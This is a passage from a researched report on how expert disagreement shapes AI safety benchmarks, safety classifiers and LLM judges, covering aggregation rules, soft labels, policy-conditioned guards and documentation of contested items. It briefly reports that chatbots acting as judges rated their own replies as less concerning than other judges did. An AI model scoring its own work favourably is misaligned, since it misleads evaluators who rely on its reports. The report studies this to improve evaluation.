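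*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares ratings of the same 1,600 news summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. For coherence, the reliability of the average was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, but the correlation between the two averages was only 0.04. The crowdworkers' scores barely distinguished the 16 systems that wrote the summaries, so adding more crowdworkers would have made the average more precise without making it useful for ranking those systems. Expertise alone may not explain the gap between the panels, because the experts also saw one another's first scores before rating again. Although the data are about summaries rather than safety, they clearly show that a reliable average is not necessarily correct.

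### What benchmark developers do

In their review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues report that practical efforts to deal with uncertainty mostly concern the reliability of human or automated evaluators, and that developers usually rely on voting and agreement statistics. They do not count how many of the benchmarks use each rule.

Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the benchmarks (198 of 210) acknowledge uncertainty. They counted any benchmark that named at least one source of uncertainty or variation, such as disagreement between evaluators, a model's sensitivity to wording, random variation in its replies or the choice of test items. The review therefore does not show how many benchmarks disclose that their labels are uncertain, and that share could be much lower.

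Recent benchmarks often combine several rules. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents notice risks and act on them, had three annotators label each item in a sample of 251. The developers kept 243 items, of which 165 had unanimous labels, 67 had a majority and 11 were tied. Reviewers then settled the unresolved cases. The final labels alone don't show that about a third of the retained items lacked a unanimous label, but the developers recorded the annotators' own labels separately and did not change them to match the final ones.

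*SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, separates faulty items from ambiguous ones. In one stage, three annotators voted on each of 3,600 instances, and a senior researcher decided the 152 without a majority. The senior researcher also reviewed 57 questions that had passed one check and failed another. The developers removed 21 of these because they did not test the intended risk. They kept and flagged the other 36, which were valid but fitted more than one category.

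For *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, experts discuss unresolved cases with the relevant policy in front of them, then record a final label and their confidence in it. The possible labels are "safe", "unsafe" and "disputed", so the experts don't have to choose a side.

### The case for and against adjudication

Adjudication is useful because, unlike voting, it has someone look at the item again. An adjudicator can notice that an annotator missed a sentence, check a drug dose or find a gap in the rubric. Adjudication also directs expert time to the cases that need it. In *Guarding with Judgment*, only 518 of the 4,032 disagreements between annotators were between the two middle options, "warn" and "review". In the rest, at least one annotator wanted to allow or refuse the content. There were only two annotators, so a vote could not settle these disagreements.

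Yu and colleagues used a form of adjudication in their review. One researcher coded each benchmark, a second checked the codes, and they discussed any differences. This method suits questions such as whether a benchmark distinguishes levels of harm, because the researchers can find the answer in the benchmark's paper.

Jafari and colleagues object that clinical judgments about chatbots have no such answer, so adjudication can produce a false consensus. Psychiatrist B told them, "There's no blood test for a good response." In the two-model example, which model looks safer could depend on the adjudicator. One who shares C's standard would count four unsafe replies for X and none for Y, while one who sides with A and B would count one for X and two for Y.

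*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* shows that changing the labeling rule can change scores even when agents' behavior stays the same. The researchers labeled the same stored actions of five phone-operating agents under two rules. The strict rule expected an agent to ask the user whenever it might need further permission, while the other let it proceed if the user's instruction already gave enough permission. Switching from the strict rule to the other cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of safe actions from 62.5% to 36.0% and moved Seed 2.0 Pro from second place to fourth. An adjudicator deciding whether an agent should have asked first needs such a rule, and will supply one if the benchmark developer hasn't written it.

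Jafari and colleagues' objection is convincing when raters disagree about standards, but many splits have other causes. Developers could ask adjudicators to record why the raters disagreed. If a rater misread the item or the rubric had a gap, a new label is justified. If the raters understood both the item and the rubric but had different standards, the adjudicator has no better claim to be right than they do. A developer who openly enforces a published policy can still choose a label in that case, because the policy settles which standard applies. Otherwise, "disputed" is a more accurate label.

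Developers could also have two adjudicators resolve the same split ratings independently. If both reach the same decisions, those decisions probably reflect something in the items. If each adjudicator tends to side with the raters who share their outlook, adjudication only adds one more vote. None of the benchmarks above reports such a test.

### Aggregation as a policy choice

Jafari and colleagues call aggregation a policy choice, because the rule determines which errors a system makes and who bears the clinical risk. This description fits disagreements about acceptable risk better than disagreements about facts that a developer can look up. With facts, the developer can check which rule recovers the right answers most often. When experts disagree about acceptable risk, the developer has to defend the rule by its consequences, and should choose it before seeing the results, because afterward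 the company behind model X would benefit from choosing a majority vote and the company behind model Y from choosing almost any other rule.

Jafari and colleagues suggest measuring each factor's reliability first, then averaging scores only where it is adequate. For *IndoNutriQA*, that would mean averaging the experts' factuality scores but reporting each expert's safety scores separately. If "adequate" means at least "good" under Cicchetti's guidelines, none of the eight factors the psychiatrists scored qualifies, even after averaging three raters' scores.

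Reliability also can't show which alternative to use, because it doesn't show why the experts disagree. On the two harm factors, the psychiatrists' low reliability probably came partly from the narrow range of their scores. Having them rate a wider range of replies might fix that, but separate scores for each outlook would not. On boundaries, the interviews and the scores both suggest that the psychiatrists applied different standards, so separate scores make more sense there.

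Jafari and colleagues also propose weighting experts by where the system will operate. The developer of a tool for a crisis line, for example, could give more weight to experts whose outlook fits that service. In the two-model example, suppose C's judgment has a weight of w and A and B share the rest equally. X's weighted count of unsafe replies is 1 + 3w, and Y's is 2 − 2w. X looks safer if w is below 20%, and Y looks safer if it is above. Equal weights give C 33%, so a fairly small reduction in C's influence reverses the ranking.

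Someone still has to decide which outlook fits the service. Psychiatrist B would probably object to choosing a safety-first psychiatrist for a crisis line, though that may seem the natural choice. Evidence on what happened to callers under different approaches could help settle the question.

Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights don't work for a general-purpose chatbot, because its next user could be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger. They suggest that a chatbot might eventually detect signs of danger in a conversation and switch standards, but they call this an unsolved problem.

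## What safety classifiers and automated judges learn from contested labels

Companies run safety classifiers on live conversations, so how a developer resolves a disagreement between experts can determine which replies users receive. Developers also use expert ratings to check LLM judges, which then score far more replies than any panel could.

### From expert ratings to a blocked reply

A developer trains a classifier on many examples, each with a label y of 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. The classifier gives each example a score p between 0 and 1. The training program measures how far the score is from the label, usually with the cross-entropy loss:

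loss = −y ln(p) − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

The program then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. Afterward the developer sets a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text, but also more harmless text.

Suppose 60% of experts would call a certain type of reply unsafe, such as one that gives no crisis line and keeps chatting with a user who is tired of everything. A majority vote labels that type of reply 1. The cross-entropy loss is then 0.51 if the classifier's score is 0.6, 0.11 if it is 0.9 and 0.01 if it is 0.99, so training pushes the score toward 1. With a soft label of 0.6, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.6 (0.67, compared with 0.98 at a score of 0.9), so the classifier learns to reproduce the split.

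| Experts who call the reply unsafe | Score learned from majority labels | Score learned from soft labels | Thresholds that block it, majority labels | Thresholds that block it, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Near 1 | 0.95 | Almost any | Below 0.95 |
| 60% | Near 1 | 0.60 | Almost any | Below 0.60 |
| 40% | Near 0 | 0.40 | Almost none | Below 0.40 |
| 5% | Near 0 | 0.05 | Almost none | Below 0.05 |

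At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier trained on soft labels blocks the same replies as one trained on majority labels. If a cautious service wants to block everything that 40% of experts object to, it can lower the soft-label classifier's threshold to 0.3. This wouldn't work with the majority-label classifier, which has learned to treat those replies like the ones that only 5% object to, so the service would need new labels.

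The table assumes that every reply of a given type gets the same majority label, as it would if one panel with stable views labeled them all. If a different three experts judged each reply of the 60% type, their majority would be "unsafe" only 65% of the time. The classifier would then be trained on similar replies with different labels and learn a score of about 0.65. A developer can also get a score of 0.6 by entering each expert's vote as a separate training example, because that score minimizes the loss. False certainty is therefore most likely when a small fixed panel labels everything and the developer keeps only the majority's answer.

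### Which users bear the mistakes

In the earlier example of 1,000 late-night messages, a classifier trained on the majority label of "unsafe" would over-block. At almost any threshold, it would block the supportive reply for everyone, including the 950 people who only wanted to talk. If the majority label were "safe", the classifier would under-block, letting the reply through even for the 50 people in acute danger.

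With soft labels, the developer can choose between these errors by moving the threshold. But all 1,000 messages look alike, so any threshold treats them all the same way. To help the 50 without interrupting the 950, the system would need more information about the users, such as what they wrote earlier.

A safety classifier's behavior could depend heavily on which experts score its training data. With a pass mark of 3 on the psychiatrists' scores for boundaries, a classifier trained on A's scores would learn to block nothing, and one trained on C's would learn to block nearly everything. Jafari and colleagues warn that safety classifiers are trained on such contested judgments as if they were ground truth, and that the same problem affects reward models, which learn from human ratings and then guide a chatbot's training. The researchers did not train either kind of model, so the size of the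 effect in a real product is unknown.

### Classifiers that take a written policy as input

In 2023, Inan and colleagues introduced Llama Guard, a language model that labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), it has 14 fixed hazard categories. A developer can exempt a category, but has to retrain the model to change the list's structure.

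OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that receive a written policy together with the text to classify, and produce a decision with their reasoning. A traditional classifier has to infer the policy from its labelers' decisions instead. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. In the psychiatrists' dispute, one developer could require every reply to say it comes from an AI, and another could decide that a referral to professional help is enough.

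This moves the contested choice from the labels to the policy, which clinicians and users can read and object to if the company publishes it. Expert labels still matter because OpenAI trained the internal version of this tool by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments about how a policy applies. If those experts interpret a vague clause strictly, the model will probably apply it strictly too. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better than the tool, and that applying a policy through reasoning takes a lot of computing time. For biology and self-harm, the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content. The slower tool reviews only that content, so the policy has no effect on anything the classifiers miss.

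Newer systems give developers more control over the rules. *AdaGuard* (2026) takes a numbered list of user-written rules and identifies which ones an AI agent broke. Its mid-sized version was 89% accurate on one test set and 72% on another at judging whether any rule had been broken. *Jev-Guard* (2026) stores policies in an editable tree. It takes about a quarter of a second to select the policy that applies and classify the case. It chose the correct branch 93% of the time, so it could apply the wrong rules in about one case in 14.

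A written policy settles a dispute only if the classifier follows it. *LPG* (2026) presents a guard designed to base each step of its reasoning on specific policy clauses instead of general ideas about safety. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested that guard by replacing the rule each case had broken with one that allowed what the original prohibited. Only 7.1% of verdicts changed, although the guard could reliably identify the relevant clause. Simply reordering the rules changed 7.5% of verdicts. A developer who switched this guard from C's rule to A's might see almost no change in what it blocked.

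General-purpose models respond much more to the policy, but they also respond to its wording. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four smaller commercial models judge records of AI agents' behavior against a policy. Changing the policy from strict to lenient flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction. They also reworded the policy in ways that three annotators had certified as equivalent. This flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate at which verdicts changed when an identical prompt was repeated. Moving exceptions to the front of the policy had the largest effect in three of the four models.

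In Weng and colleagues' figures, the change in strictness had a far larger effect than the cosmetic changes, so the figures don't support their conclusion that the models respond to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. Cosmetic changes still matter when two systems have similar scores. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra flips after equivalent rewording.

### Inferring raters' unwritten policies

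*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* tries to recover the rules that annotators apply from their labels alone. Pairs of its five language models disagreed on 10% to 20% of BeaverTails replies about drugs and weapons. To explain why, the researchers built a vocabulary of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, and used software to mark about ten as present in each text. They then fitted a simple model for each annotator that predicts its labels from those concepts. One version gives each concept a weight and adds up the weights, while another uses rules such as "unsafe if these two concepts appear together". These weights or rules are the inferred policy, which researchers can compare between annotators.

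The researchers tested the method in three ways. First, they used the inferred policies to predict the language models' labels on new items from two datasets. The predictions were correct for 71% to 83% of the labels, although the paper's abstract reports accuracy above 80%. Second, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the inferred policies correctly left out the exempted topic each time. Third, they edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that an inferred policy relied on, and checked whether the annotator changed its label too. The annotator and its inferred policy gave the same label to most of the edited texts, though some edits only added a disclaimer.

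The inferred policies got 17% to 29% of the labels wrong, while the annotators disagreed with one another on only 10% to 20%. Some apparent differences between two annotators' policies could therefore be errors in the fitted models. The test with GPT-4o doesn't rule this out, because the two runs differed over an entire topic. Experts who share a rubric would usually have much smaller disagreements.

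The method was still useful on human ratings from DICES. Comparison with the expert labels showed that some raters had marked conversations unsafe because of what the user wrote, when their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions could fix that. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions did not settle either point, so a developer would have to set the policy. The researchers also inferred policies for demographic groups. Most groups had rules that identified conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe, and a model trained on majority labels would not learn those rules.

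Applying the method to clinicians would require a suitable list of concepts. In an inferred policy, a concept can only make a text less safe, so the method would miss Psychiatrist C's rule that a reply needs an AI reminder unless the researchers added a concept for replies without one. Interviews would still be necessary because labels can't show whether a rater would defend a rule or follows it out of habit.

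### Why human agreement limits the validation of LLM judges

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing its scores with experts' scores. If the experts disagree, the judge can't match all of them, so even a perfect judge would appear to make mistakes.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares an LLM judge's scores with ratings from 27 medical doctors. A language model played 30 types of vulnerable user in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and the judge scored the chatbots' replies. The doctors rated 375 of the exchanges from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful), giving 488 ratings. The correlation between a doctor's ratings and the judge's was 0.49. Between two doctors it was 0.41, based on 104 exchanges that at least two of them had rated. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the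 judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment.

Suppose each doctor's rating combines a view the doctors share with a personal deviation from it. If two doctors correlate at 0.41, a judge that reproduced the shared view perfectly would correlate with one doctor at √0.41, or 0.64. The judge's observed correlation with one doctor is 0.49, which implies that it correlates with the shared view at 0.49 / 0.64, or 0.77. A single doctor correlates with the shared view at 0.64 and the average of two doctors at 0.76, so the judge predicts it about as well as the average of two doctors does. These estimates are rough because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.41 runs from about 0.24 to 0.56.

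A judge can match experts better than they match one another without being more correct. A comparison of two doctors includes both doctors' personal deviations, but a comparison of a doctor and the judge includes only one doctor's. A consistent judge can therefore reach higher agreement even if the doctors' shared view is wrong. If most doctors underestimated how reassurance can feed a compulsion, a judge that made the same mistake would match them better than one that assessed the risk correctly. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret another medical evaluation this way, attributing the higher ICC of a panel of language models (0.47, compared with 0.43 for clinicians) to the models' self-consistency rather than better judgment.

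The choice of doctors and statistics also limits the audit. Only ten of the 27 doctors reported a specialty or type of practice, and none of the ten was a psychiatrist. The researchers subtracted each doctor's average score before calculating the correlations, which removed differences in strictness. With those differences included, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single doctor was 0.31. The researchers chose exchanges from every level of the judge's scale, which probably raised both correlations above what a typical set of replies would give.

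The judge's scores for whole conversations barely changed when the researchers paraphrased the rubric (ICC 0.96). But when they used four of the tested chatbots as judges, each model rated its own replies as less concerning than the other judges did. Repeating the evaluation would not reveal a bias like this, because it recurs in every run.

*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, reports a smaller comparison. Two psychologists read pairs of conversations in Mexican Spanish and chose the better one in each pair. They agreed on 47% of 17 pairs, while an LLM judge agreed with one psychologist on 76% of 21 pairs and with the other on 60% of 15. Chacón Sartori points out that the judge met or exceeded the psychologists' agreement with each other. But the psychologists agreed no more than chance would predict, so their choices show no sign of a shared view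 for the judge to match. The judge's choices may just have resembled the first psychologist's. The sample is too small to tell, since 47% of 17 pairs has a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 72%.

*EMPATH* also compares two judges from different companies. They scored 57 other conversations within one point of each other 93% of the time and ranked three chatbots in the same order. Chacón Sartori calls this evidence of reliability, not validity. When one judge rescored the conversations with yes-or-no criteria instead of a 1-to-10 scale, Claude Opus 4.7 moved from second place to first, so the judges' earlier agreement had not shown which chatbot was better.

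LLM judges also do worse on items that divide people. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents UPHELD, a dataset in which five people rated each AI-written turn in a conversation. The table shows how often an LLM judge matched the raters' most common answer.

| Raters who gave the most common answer | Judge using a 1–5 scale | Judge answering yes or no |
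|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 34% | 75.5% |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 38% | 80% |
| 5 of 5 | 63% | 93% |

The raters judged whether a turn matched a scriptwriter's version in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable way to continue the conversation. None of these labels measures safety, so the figures can't be used to predict a safety judge's accuracy. The pattern probably carries over to safety labels, because when only two of five people support the "correct" answer, a judge that gives another answer has not necessarily made a mistake. Subasic and colleagues treat disagreement as a measure of an item's difficulty, but an easy item can also divide people who want different things from a reply.

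### Sending contested cases to human reviewers

Jafari and colleagues suggest that when experts are likely to disagree about a reply, the system should treat this as a warning sign and either behave more conservatively or send the case to a person. This is straightforward for items that a panel has already rated. In a live conversation, nobody has rated the reply, so the system has to predict whether experts would disagree.

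Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases would produce disagreement, and barely succeeded. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen split case gets a higher predicted risk of disagreement than a randomly chosen unanimous one, so guessing would score 0.5. Simple features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion gave 0.58, and numerical representations of the full text's meaning gave 0.485. If the predicted risks follow a bell curve among both split and unanimous cases, an AUC of 0.58 means that sending reviewers the fifth of cases with the highest predicted risk would catch about 27% of the splits, compared with 20% for a fifth chosen at random.

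The HealthBench data make disagreement look somewhat harder to predict than it is. Most cases had only two physicians, who would agree half the time even on a case that divided the whole profession evenly. If 45% of cases divided physicians evenly and the rest divided nobody, the disagreement rate would be the observed 22.5%, and a program that identified every contested case would have an AUC of only about 0.85. The HealthBench results are far below even that. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of eye scans that reached 0.78, so experts' disagreement may be easier to predict in more standardized tasks.

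A score near 0.5 from a classifier trained on soft labels is another possible trigger. It could mean that experts would disagree, but it could also mean that the classifier has seen few similar texts. Disagreement between several LLM judges is easy to measure, but the judges can agree on cases that divide experts.

Missing information may be a more practical trigger for human review. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of the HealthBench cases that other physicians had tagged as lacking context, compared with 25.8% of those with enough context. A chatbot can often ask for the missing details itself. Serious possible harm is another reason for review, even when experts would probably agree on most replies. For example, a company could have people check replies about suicide because a mistake could be fatal.

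Review by one person doesn't settle a dispute about standards. If 60% of psychiatrists would block a reply, the outcome depends on which psychiatrist reviews it. Human review helps most when the reviewer has more information than the classifier had, can contact the user or follows an agreed protocol. It also has to be fast, because a person in crisis can't wait hours for a decision.

Choosing more conservative behavior, the other option Jafari and colleagues suggest, also means taking a side in the dispute. For a suicidal user, it would usually mean ending the supportive conversation sooner and referring the person elsewhere, which is the over-escalation the researchers warn about.

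## How to document contested items

People who use a benchmark rarely took part in rating it, so they learn that experts disagreed only if the developer recorded it. Suppose a clinic reads that a chatbot passed 86% of a mental health benchmark. To interpret that figure, the clinic needs to know how many labels some experts disagreed with, why they disagreed, whose standard decided the labels, and whether the labels are still current. The table shows what the developer would have to record.

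| What the user needs to know | Record for each item | Record for the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| How far the score depends on contested labels | Every rating, with a code for the rater, and the rater's confidence | Reliability for each dimension; items dropped and why |
| Why the experts differed | Each rater's reason, any missing context, the type of disagreement | How the experts trained and what they could see |
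| Whose standard decided | How the team settled the split, and any dissent | Who the experts were, who chose them and who paid them |
| Whether the label is still current | Date and rubric version | Text of every rubric version; date of the next review |

Each rater needs to keep the same identifying code throughout the set. Otherwise a reader can't tell one rater who dissents on thirty items from thirty raters who each dissent once, and can't check whether one rater is stricter than the rest.

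Many developers leave out even simpler information, such as which risks a benchmark does not cover. Yu and colleagues recommend a section listing these risks, and found that only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed (34%) were explicit about them.

### A complete record for one item

In this invented item, a user writes that they get nervous before work presentations and asks how to calm down. The chatbot suggests slow breathing and rehearsing with a friend, and adds that a doctor or counselor can help if the nerves start to interfere with daily life. It doesn't mention that it is an AI. Two clinicians, R1 and R2, rate the reply.

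| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | MH-042, version 1, with the full text of the request and the reply |
| What the raters saw | The request and the reply, without the model's name, the user's history or the app's screen |
| Rubric | Version 1.2; harm and boundaries, each from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with a pass mark of 4 |
| Harm | R1: 5, high confidence. R2: 5, high confidence |
| Boundaries | R1: 4, high confidence. R2: 2, medium confidence |
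| R1's reason | "Ordinary advice, and it mentions professional help. A disclaimer would add nothing here." |
| R2's reason | "The user should know this is software before acting on health advice." |
| Missing context | Whether the app always displays an AI notice. If it does, R2 would give a 4. R1's score would stay the same |
| Checks | Both raters reread the item and the rubric and kept their scores |
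| Type of disagreement | Different standards. The rubric does not specify whether a referral can replace an AI notice |
| How the team settled it | Harm: pass. Boundaries: no single label |
| Labels by standard | Boundaries: pass if a referral is enough, fail if every reply needs an AI notice |
| Dissent | None on harm. On boundaries, both ratings stand |
| History | Rated March 3, 2026. Coordinator K1 classified the split and both raters approved the wording. Next review: March 2027, or when the rubric changes |

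The clinicians write their reasons before they see each other's scores, because someone who already knows about a disagreement may defend their score instead of explaining it.

The entry on missing context is useful to buyers. A company can treat this reply as acceptable to both clinicians if its app always displays an AI notice, but not if it sends the same replies by text message.

The type of disagreement is the least certain entry because it is the coordinator's interpretation unless someone has tested it. The form should therefore allow "unknown". A second person could also classify a sample of the disagreements so the developer can report how often the two classifications match.

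### Two datasets that keep individual ratings

In *AURA-Eval*, a test of how AI agents handle risk, three annotators from a pool of six labeled each item in the human-checked sample without seeing the automated judges' labels. *AURA-Eval* stores these labels separately from the final ones and reports agreement for each dimension. Alpha was 0.76 for whether an action was safe, 0.73 for the type of action, and 0.51 for how well the agent's reasoning recognized the risk. The main results therefore rely on the two action dimensions. Reporting only the pooled alpha of 0.74 would have hidden the low agreement on risk recognition.

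The developers also explain why they dropped eight of the 251 sampled items. Four came from scenarios without a clear user request, and the developers removed these and similar scenarios from the benchmark. The other four were contested rather than faulty, because more than one label was defensible. Three of the contested items concerned the type of action. On the 77 remaining items of that kind, pairs of annotators agreed 78% of the time. If no two annotators had agreed on the three dropped items, including them would have lowered the figure to 75%. Readers can estimate this small effect only because the developers gave their reasons for dropping the items.

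*AURA-Eval* also shows how a count of contested cases can mislead. Three language models judged every reply in the full benchmark, and the developers called a judgment contested only if all three chose different labels. The only safety labels are "safe" and "unsafe", so three judges can never all differ. The developers therefore found no contested safety judgments for any of the 20 tested models, and their count leaves out every two-to-one split.

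When the five automated judges in the human check agreed unanimously on a safety label, it matched the human label for 37 of 38 actions, but when they split, the majority's label matched for only 29 of 46. A developer who stores the votes lets users see which labels are less trustworthy.

Jafari and colleagues released the three psychiatrists' individual ratings, and their paper includes the full rubric, each psychiatrist's average on every factor, and a profile of each psychiatrist. Readers can therefore see that the paper interprets its two harm scales backwards, a mistake they could not have found from averaged labels alone.

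The reasons are less complete. The psychiatrists mostly described general habits in their interviews, so a user would have to guess why A and B differed on a particular reply about self-harm.

### A score report with the contested items shown separately

Suppose the benchmark that contains MH-042 has 200 items. On 170 of them, all the clinicians want the same behavior from a chatbot. On the other 30, one group requires an AI notice in every reply, and the other accepts a referral to professional help. Here are invented results for two models.

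| Items passed | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed items (170) | 153 (90%) | 148 (87%) |
| Contested items (30), if every reply needs a notice | 6 (20%) | 24 (80%) |
| Contested items (30), if a referral is enough | 27 (90%) | 21 (70%) |
| All 200 items, if every reply needs a notice | 159 (79.5%) | 172 (86%) |
| All 200 items, if a referral is enough | 180 (90%) | 169 (84.5%) |

Model P's lead on the agreed items is within the margin of error, which is about 7 percentage points either way. The overall ranking depends on the standard, since Q looks safer to a clinic that wants a notice in every reply and P looks safer to one that accepts a referral. If the benchmark had published only a majority label for each item, one of these clinics would have received the wrong ranking without knowing it.

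Steunebrink (2026) similarly argues in *How to Create a Benchmark* that tests of AI agents should produce diagnostic results and not just an average. The extra rows require more work because each new model produces new replies. To rate them, the developer needs raters from both groups or an automated judge that applies each group's written rule. The developer should check that judge separately against each group's ratings.

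Developers often look for difficult cases, so they should also warn readers that contested items make up 15% of the benchmark but may be a much smaller share of real conversations. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm prompts. Such prompts made up about 0.05% of a collection of real conversations, so roughly one in 90,000 queries would be a self-harm prompt that the model answers. A developer could weight contested items in the same way if usage data existed for them. Yu and colleagues also advise calling benchmark results observed frequencies instead of probabilities, since the prompts are not a random sample of what users write.

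### Experts who state their outlook before rating

A developer can write a report like this only if they know which experts hold which standard. Jafari and colleagues recommend that future projects ask experts to declare their clinical framework before they start rating. This method, which they call framework-declared annotation, produces ratings sorted by framework instead of one combined score. Because experts declare their framework first, they can't adjust it to fit scores they have already given.

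They may still describe themselves inaccurately. Jafari and colleagues define a framework as the mental models and decision-making methods clinicians use in practice, shaped by guidelines and by professional, personal and cultural experience. Few people could summarize all that on a form. For example, a question about theoretical orientation would not have distinguished Rater A from Rater B, because both listed a biopsychosocial orientation.

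Specific questions may work better. A developer could ask every expert in advance whether each reply needs to remind the user that they are talking to an AI, how serious an unnecessary referral is, and whether a safe but cold reply should pass. The developer can then use the answers to predict how the experts will judge particular items, and check those predictions.

The check needs more experts than most panels have. Suppose seven clinicians rate the same items. Before rating, three say that every reply needs an AI notice, and four say that a referral is enough. Seven people can be divided into a group of three and a group of four in 35 ways. For each division, the developer calculates how much more the clinicians agree within their groups than across them. If the stated outlooks had nothing to do with the ratings, the division based on them would show the largest difference only one time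 in 35, or about 3%. Six clinicians can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible result would occur by chance one time in ten.

Declaring an outlook could also change the ratings. A clinician who has just ticked "safety first" may rate more strictly to be consistent. To measure this, the developer could have a random half of the experts answer the outlook questions after rating instead of before.

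Provisional categories can also become fixed, as Stanford HAI's description of the three psychiatrists' outlooks already suggests. If a form offers those three options, later studies will find three outlooks, and developers may recruit one expert of each kind and consider the profession covered. Experts should be able to choose several options, write their own or choose none. A clinician can be strict about AI notices and relaxed about referrals, so it makes sense to group experts separately for each dimension, and only where their answers predict their ratings.

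### What existing documentation standards ask

Several existing tools cover parts of this record. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al.) lists questions for anyone who publishes a dataset. Bender and Friedman designed data statements for language datasets. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz et al.) covers projects that rely on paid annotators, and *BetterBench* (Reuel et al.) provides criteria for judging benchmarks.

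| Tool | Questions about the raters | Questions about their disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Datasheets for Datasets* | Who collected the data and how they were paid | None specifically, but general questions about errors, noise and whether the raw data still exist |
| Data statements | Demographics and relevant training | None |
| *CrowdWorkSheets* | How the developer chose and paid them, and whose perspectives mattered | Patterns and possible causes of disagreement, and how individual answers relate to the released labels |
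| *BetterBench* | Whether domain experts took part | None specifically, but criteria on normative assumptions and on uncertainty in the results |

*CrowdWorkSheets* is the best starting point. With the other three tools, a developer could answer every question well and still publish only majority labels. Díaz and colleagues had crowdworkers in mind, but most of their questions apply equally well to psychiatrists or virologists. The answers describe a dataset as a whole, so a developer would still need a record for each item.

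The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on running benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, mainly for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft in January 2026, describes its three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks that fit an objective, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. Many of these staff use answer keys that other people made, so the part on reporting would be the natural place for a rule about contested items.

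NIST accepted comments until March 31, 2026, and does not appear to have issued a final version. Its list of recent news showed none in early December. It has meanwhile announced a draft on a related subject in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). That draft belongs to a new numbered series and is open for comment until February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI, and uplift is how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task.

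Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union built on the January draft in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which still linked to the draft's initial version in July. The guidance doesn't cover tests of whether models refuse requests or how likely they are to behave in certain ways, so it excludes most safety benchmarks. Two of its practices would still help. Evaluators who revise a scoring rubric should record what they changed, why, and how the results changed. They should also check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. For contested items, that check requires the developer to specify whose judgments the scores should match.

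### Expert time, privacy and secrecy

Written reasons take the most time. If each reason took a minute, the psychiatrists' 8,640 scores would have required 144 extra hours, or 48 per person. A developer could ask for reasons only when experts disagree, which would cut the work by about two thirds in *AURA-Eval*. But experts may have forgotten their reasoning by the time someone notices the disagreement. A reasonable compromise is to have experts pick a reason from a short list for every rating, and write a sentence only for the items they disagree on, before they see anyone else's score.

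Detailed records can also reveal who the experts are. Jafari and colleagues published each psychiatrist's specialty, years of experience, theoretical orientation and types of therapy, along with interview quotes. Someone who works with one of the three psychiatrists might recognize them from that description and look up how they scored replies about suicide. An ethics board may not catch the problem. This study was exempt from ethics review because the psychiatrists took part as professional consultants, not as research subjects.

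Developers can describe experts in broad ranges, such as "10 to 20 years of experience", and give each expert a new code in every dataset. They could share exact profiles only with researchers who agree to keep them confidential. Results grouped by outlook need particular care, because a group with one member reveals that person's ratings. Experts should know before they start what the developer plans to publish, since some may rate differently if their employer could read the scores.

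In biosecurity, an expert's reason for a judgment can be more dangerous than the prompt. A note that a reply "supplies the step most people get wrong" would show an attacker which step matters. A developer can keep prompts and reasons under restricted access and publish only how many items the experts disagreed on, by broad topic and type of disagreement. Outsiders would have to trust those numbers unless an independent auditor with access to the full records confirmed them.

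A public file of items, reasons and labels is an answer key that may end up in the training data of new models, even if its contents are harmless. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. A developer could publish full records for perhaps a fifth of the items and hold back the rest.

### How developers could game the report

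Reporting results under several standards lets companies choose which one to advertise. Model P's developer could accurately advertise 90% and Model Q's developer 86%, each using the standard that suits its model. One developer interviewed by Li and colleagues, the specialist in evaluation methods, saw corporate safety benchmarks as often part of a public relations campaign. The benchmark's license or leaderboard rules could require anyone who publishes a score to give the results under every standard.

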